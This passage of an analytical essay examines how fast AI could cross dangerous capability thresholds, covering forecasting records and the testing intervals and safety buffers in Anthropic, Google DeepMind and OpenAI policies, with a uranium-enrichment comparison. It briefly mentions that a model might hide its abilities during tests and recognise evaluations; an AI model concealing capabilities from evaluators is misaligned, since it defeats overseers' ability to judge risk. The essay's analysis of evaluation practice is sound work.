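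The difference comes mostly from a new method, deep neural networks trained on games and combined with search. People took decades to find this method, but once they had it, a computer could cross the range again in days. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, after three days of training, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. If the step from average to expert AI research needs a discovery like this, we can't use the rate of progress in chess or Go to predict when it will come.

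### Uranium

Uranium enrichment shows how badly a percentage can describe the work that remains. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Going from 20% to 90% takes much less work than the gap between those percentages suggests.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work, using the function

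V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235. The work needed is V for the product plus V for the waste, minus V for the starting material, each multiplied by its mass. If a plant starts from natural uranium, leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, and reuses the leftovers from its later stages, the formula gives:

| Enrichment | Share of the work for 90% already done |
|---|---|
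| 5% (typical of reactor fuel) | 78% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

The common claim that most of the work of enriching uranium is over at 20% is therefore right. A plant that took a year to reach 20% needs only about another month at the same capacity to reach 90%, because enrichment consists mainly of removing uranium-238. A kilogram of uranium-235 comes in about 140 kilograms of natural uranium, but that total is down to 5 kilograms at 20% and a little over one at 90%.

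With uranium, the remaining effort can be calculated from physics. Nobody has such a formula for AI. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point by comparing AI to human evolution. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in size, yet only humans have gone to the moon. It argues that because nobody knows exactly which changes in the brain made this possible, nobody can look at an AI and tell how far it is from a similar change.

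The argument is a better reason to be uncertain about how much work remains than to expect that little does. It compares human history with the much slower pace of evolution, but most progress between the first fires and the moon landing came from people building on each other's knowledge, and AI models start with much of that knowledge. Still, in uranium enrichment, a scale can look 20% complete when 92% of the work is done. FrontierMath's faulty problems also made progress look smaller than it was, though by less.

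### Finished cases are easier to find

All the short stretches in mathematics and hacking began in 2025 or 2026, and any stretch that began then and has already ended can only have been short. Suppose ten stretches start on the same day and take one year, two years and so on up to ten. After three years, a researcher who looks only at the finished cases finds three, which average two years, while the average for all ten is 5.5. The researcher has to count the unfinished cases too, at least as "longer than three years", or the estimate will be far too low.

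Benchmarks make this worse because their designers want problems that current models fail but later ones might solve, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero for ten years attracts little attention. Announcements of success are also selective. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten such problems, and its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried others without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI has not said how many. Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed list of 68 problems is a much better test, because its results include every failure.

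The recorded date of a milestone can also be too late. After OpenAI's announcement, the older models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved one of the ten results when people asked them to. Knowing that a proof was possible may have helped, but the models apparently had part of the ability for some time before anyone asked the right question.

### How good the forecasts were

Forecasters at least make their predictions before they know which cases will finish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades 421 people's predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them had at most a few years of experience in AI.

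| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
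| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(The second starting values are from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open.)

The forecasters did well for a year of rapid change, but their forecasts tended to be too low. The result was above the median forecast on every question in the table except SWE-bench Verified, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The errors on the two questions about dangerous capabilities are the most worrying because safety thresholds are based on these abilities, though two questions are not much evidence of a pattern. The median forecaster was 20 points too low on hacking and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to people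 with only basic training. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which both biology experts and forecasters with excellent records drastically underestimated this kind of help.

Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on these questions as those who expected it later. Predicting next year's benchmark scores accurately apparently doesn't help much in judging how far AI still has to go, because people can interpret the same scores differently.

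Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* did worse. In May 2026 they put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%, and their median forecast was between 60% and 70%. Astra passed 90% in September. The correction explains part of the gap between forecast and result, since the market's rules allow an updated test of comparable difficulty.

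Predictions about broad abilities, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it rates as mostly false, and a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, which none did. After coding is automated, it would be reasonable to expect again that AI will pass narrow tests sooner than people think but become broadly competent later than enthusiasts say.

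Kokotajlo has one of the best long-range forecasting records. In 2021 he described year by year what AI would look like up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls those predictions almost entirely right. Its author worked with him on AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge, but he does list exceptions. American limits on chip exports and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than Kokotajlo had expected, and the flood of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come.

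In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The leading company's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had the top score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, but seven of them were about compute, so that average would have been weighted heavily toward it.

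By August, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. The increase is partly because the forecasters stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had done poorly. They also list several events in the scenario that haven't happened. For example, China has not merged its AI projects into one, and the leading American companies are not yet secure against their own AI agents. The largest error was about public attention, which hadn't grown at all in the survey they had chosen.

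Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so progress somewhat slower than the scenario is a modest error for a forecast of this kind. But the grades so far cover only the period before the milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected 13 months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, which would become about 17 months at a 75% pace. There is little reason to trust that estimate, because the 13 months depend on AI speeding up research far more than it has in any period that anyone has been able to grade.

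## How do developers judge whether a model is close to a dangerous threshold?

Developers try to act before a model becomes dangerous, so they test for a *precursor*, an easier capability that they expect the model to gain first. When a model shows the precursor, the developer strengthens safeguards or stops training. The *safety buffer* is the margin between the test result that triggers this response and the dangerous threshold.

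The buffer has to be larger than the progress a company can make before it tests again and responds. In the worst case, a model only just fails to show the precursor. The company carries on until the next test, then needs time to run that test and act on the result. Suppose effective compute grows k-fold between tests and g-fold a year, and testing and responding take t years. The buffer must then be at least

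B = k × g^t.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) chose to test at every 4x increase in effective compute and aimed for a buffer of 6x. The difference leaves a factor of 1.5 for progress while the tests are under way. At tenfold growth a year, a company uses up the 4x in about 7 months and the remaining 1.5 in another two. Both periods shrink if research speeds up:

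| Growth in effective compute | Time to use up 4x | Time left in a 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 35-fold a year | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 100-fold a year | 3.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,000-fold a year | 2.4 months | 3 weeks |

The 35-fold rate is Anthropic's rough estimate for 2018 to 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reaches it by multiplying 4.2x a year from training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements made after the initial training. Progress compounds, so twice that pace is roughly 1,000-fold a year. Anthropic wanted to finish each thorough assessment within about a month, which would fit inside the buffer at 35-fold growth but not at 1,000-fold.

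Tying the interval between tests to effective compute at least makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. A fixed three-month interval would cover a 1.8-fold increase in effective compute if growth were tenfold a year, but a 5.6-fold increase if growth were 1,000-fold a year.

### Anthropic's first policy

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and rated its own models at the time ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could complete half of a set of tasks related to copying themselves and surviving without human help.

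Anthropic promised to test after every 4x increase, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. If a model reached the trigger before the stronger security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the tests had been too cautious, it would write new ones. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

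This plan was clear, but the 6x was very hard to verify. To know that a test gives a 6x warning, a company has to know how much more effective compute it takes to get from passing the test to reaching the threshold. Davidson's plausible range for a much longer gap spanned several orders of magnitude, while a factor of 6 is less than one order of magnitude. Perhaps short gaps are easier to estimate, but nobody had measured this one.

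The tests were also rough. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique from 2024, an Anthropic employee says the company set a "yellow line" below each threshold, at the score where the company could no longer rule out the danger. A commenter replies that the line for autonomy consisted of five tasks, apparently of the same kind as the tasks that defined the threshold. If so, a model able to do 60% of such tasks would pass at most two of the five about a third of the time. The commenter also suggests that one success in ten tries was enough to pass a task, which may have made the test more cautious.

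### From a fixed buffer to a written argument

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 6x figure because, it said, the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It then had to make a case that each model was far enough below every threshold, or treat the model as having crossed one. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, though it also leaves the company to judge what counts as "far enough".

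Anthropic now had to do a new assessment when a model was 4x ahead of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements after training had accumulated. It had raised the second limit from three months because quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. It had also missed a deadline by three days, according to the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

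By Anthropic's own growth estimate, the longer interval would have used up the old buffer. At 35-fold a year, effective compute grows 5.9-fold in six months and about 8-fold after another month of testing. The critic thought six months was fine at the time, but expected it to become uncomfortable once models were closer to danger and progress was faster. The critic would then want the final model tested before each release, while recognising that this delays releases and tempts companies to rush the tests.

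The 2025 version of the policy also uses a precursor to save work. It had two thresholds for AI research: an AI that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and one that could cause the 1,000-fold annual growth described above. Anthropic would rule out both if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Until 2024, Anthropic treated autonomy at about this level as a threshold in itself, but it decided that these abilities did not yet call for stronger safeguards.

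A precursor like this stops being useful once models have it. The range of two to eight hours is also wide, spanning two doublings of the time horizon, or about eight months at the recent rate. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, was probably past that range by February 2026, so the software test could no longer rule out much and Anthropic had to assess research ability directly.

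### What Anthropic asks of itself now

Also in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 and dropped the testing intervals. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report covering what its models can do, how they could cause harm, what protections the company has in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, it must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

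These rules give the public more information, but they don't guarantee a fixed margin below the threshold. At 35-fold growth, effective compute increases by a factor of 2.4 to 5.9 between consecutive Risk Reports. The policy doesn't require a new assessment after a given rise in effective compute, and crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop training.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

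Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. This work makes a dangerous model safer to release, but it doesn't measure how far away the next threshold is.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

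Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 relied on *early warning evaluations*, meant to flag any model that might reach one of these levels before it was next tested. The company aimed to test at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. It promised an adequate buffer but didn't specify the size, which by the formula above would have to be larger than 6x.

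Google DeepMind has since used the term *alert threshold* for the result that sets off its preparations. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed one for cyberattacks. The model hadn't reached the dangerous level, but the company thought a revised version might reach it within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. One of its dangerous levels for machine-learning research in 2025 would be reached by an AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost.

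The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger. A model is *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

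OpenAI's High level for AI research meant that a model helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical meant fully automated research, which could show up as a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A High rating can therefore be a warning that Critical may be next, although OpenAI didn't specify how much progress separates the two levels.

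### When the precursor gives too little warning

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A company that relies on a safety buffer also assumes that a precursor ability will appear before the dangerous one and that the gap between them will be as large as it expects, and either assumption could be wrong.

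OpenAI went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months, which shows how small the gap between levels can be. If its effective compute grew tenfold a year, it increased less than 4x in that time, so a company testing at Anthropic's old interval could have gone from one level to the next without a test in between. This estimate is rough because neither the time between the levels nor OpenAI's growth rate is known exactly, but it suggests that a 6x buffer might be too small for some dangers.

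A dangerous capability seems less likely to arrive without its precursor in AI research than in biological weapons development. It is hard to imagine an AI that can replace a research team but can't do a few hours of programming. But a model might do badly on a broad biology test and still be a great help to a group with the one step the group can't manage. A model might also have the precursor and hide it. Anthropic's 2023 policy warned that a future model with goals of its own might conceal what it can do when tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale.

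### How one margin gets used several times

The 4x testing interval takes up most of a 6x buffer, and the rest has to cover both the time needed for testing and any performance the testers fail to get out of the model. If better prompting is worth another 2x in effective compute, the total is 8x, more than the buffer. Anthropic admitted that it had probably missed substantial abilities when it tested Claude 3. Responding to the critique, an Anthropic employee said the model was far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. That was reasonable in 2024, but it becomes less so as new models get closer to the thresholds.

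Improvements after training use up the same margin, even if the company never trains another model. Anthropic informally estimates their effect at 3x a year. If thieves stole a model that had just reached the trigger and improved it at that rate, they would use up a 6x buffer in about 20 months. The 2023 policy partly allowed for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% as much as its training could bring it to that level. The 2025 version also called for some headroom, but Anthropic acknowledged that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

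The 3x could be too high, as the critique's author suspected. But progress of this kind can come in jumps, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around the model changed.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' safety policies and found that they rarely justify their safety margins quantitatively. To help outsiders check its margin, a company could at least publish the growth rate it assumes, the time it needs to respond and the estimated gap between test and threshold. Even a wide range for each would show which assumption the margin depends on.

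### How late or weak tests cost warning time

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how testers track a danger that grows over time. In this model, testing can fail because testers underestimate how dangerous current systems are or because they notice too late that a system has crossed a threshold. Competition between companies and uncertainty about how AI will develop make both failures worse.

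An invented example shows how much warning is at stake. Suppose a model gains the precursor at a random point between two tests, and each later test detects it with probability p. If tests are m months apart, the average delay before detection is

m/2 + m × (1 − p)/p.

A 6x buffer lasts 9.3 months at tenfold growth and 4.7 months at hundredfold growth. The last two columns give the chance that the model reaches the threshold before any test has detected the precursor:

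| Months between tests | Chance that a test detects the precursor | Average delay | Missed at 10-fold growth | Missed at 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.5 months | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 months | 12% | 36% |
| 6 | 100% | 3 months | 0% | 22% |
| 6 | 50% | 9 months | 36% | 61% |

At tenfold growth, perfect tests every six months are enough, but if each test works only half the time, testing fails in 36% of cases. The failure rate is the same at 100-fold growth with tests every three months, because doubling the frequency of tests makes up for a doubling in the speed of progress. So Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six was worthwhile only if the extra time made its tests considerably better.

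The example is too optimistic because it treats each test as a fresh chance to detect an ability. If a test misses an ability because nobody has thought of the right way to ask, repeating it every month won't help. The example also assumes that the company gets results and responds at once, but good tests can be slow. Anthropic (2026), explaining the rewrite of its policy, describes supporting a long laboratory trial on biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

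### Thresholds that move

A company can also change the distance to a threshold by redefining it. Anthropic has done this several times for automated AI research:

| Version | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | it can replace an entry-level remote researcher, or effective compute grows 1,000-fold in a year |
| February 2026 | it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
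| July 2026 | it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further |

Replacing the whole research staff is much harder than replacing its most junior member, so the change raises this part of the threshold. Anthropic now covers some of the risks from less capable AI under a separate threshold, for misaligned AI that the company relies on heavily. The speed requirement has changed less. Doubling the pace of progress still means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

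In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would be without AI but the overall pace stays constant. It reasons that other causes of slowdown may keep offsetting AI's help. They might do so for years, but if the cause is a chip shortage, new data centres could end it fairly suddenly, and a warning would then come too late to be useful.

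The critique's author had raised a related problem with the 1,000-fold rule, which is that a company that waits until it has *observed* a year of doubled progress will by then be moving even faster. The rule also demands more of AI than it appears to, because if compute keeps growing at 4.2x a year, the other sources of progress have to advance 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Version 3.4 helps with the first problem by counting progress that Anthropic *expects* as well as progress it has seen. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That is close to the new threshold, but the policy requires the pace of progress in overall capability to double.

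Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons has become harder to meet in one way and easier in another. In February 2026, a model had to be able to significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has had to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. In June, Anthropic judged that its newest models were still below this threshold. Because the definition and the models changed within weeks of each other, outsiders can't easily tell how much closer the models have come to it. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the definition to keep its models below the threshold, and the clearer definition may well be an improvement.

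### What the developers reply

Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It says its preset levels were far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It says it applied the stronger safeguards anyway in such cases. This is how a buffer is supposed to work, and it is probably the best evidence for the old policy.

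Anthropic no longer promises to pause because, it argues, if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This reason has little to do with measurement. Some critics don't accept it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that the company abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

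Anthropic's argument is strongest when a rival is close behind. The company doesn't explain, though, why it couldn't keep a fixed testing interval, which would take some time and staff but wouldn't require it to stop training.

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down though no rule required it to. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher security and alignment standards, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

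If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay gives the company more time to prepare, but the next model will be no further from a threshold when training starts. The company chose when to delay and for how long, so outsiders can't count on another delay when a model comes closer to one.
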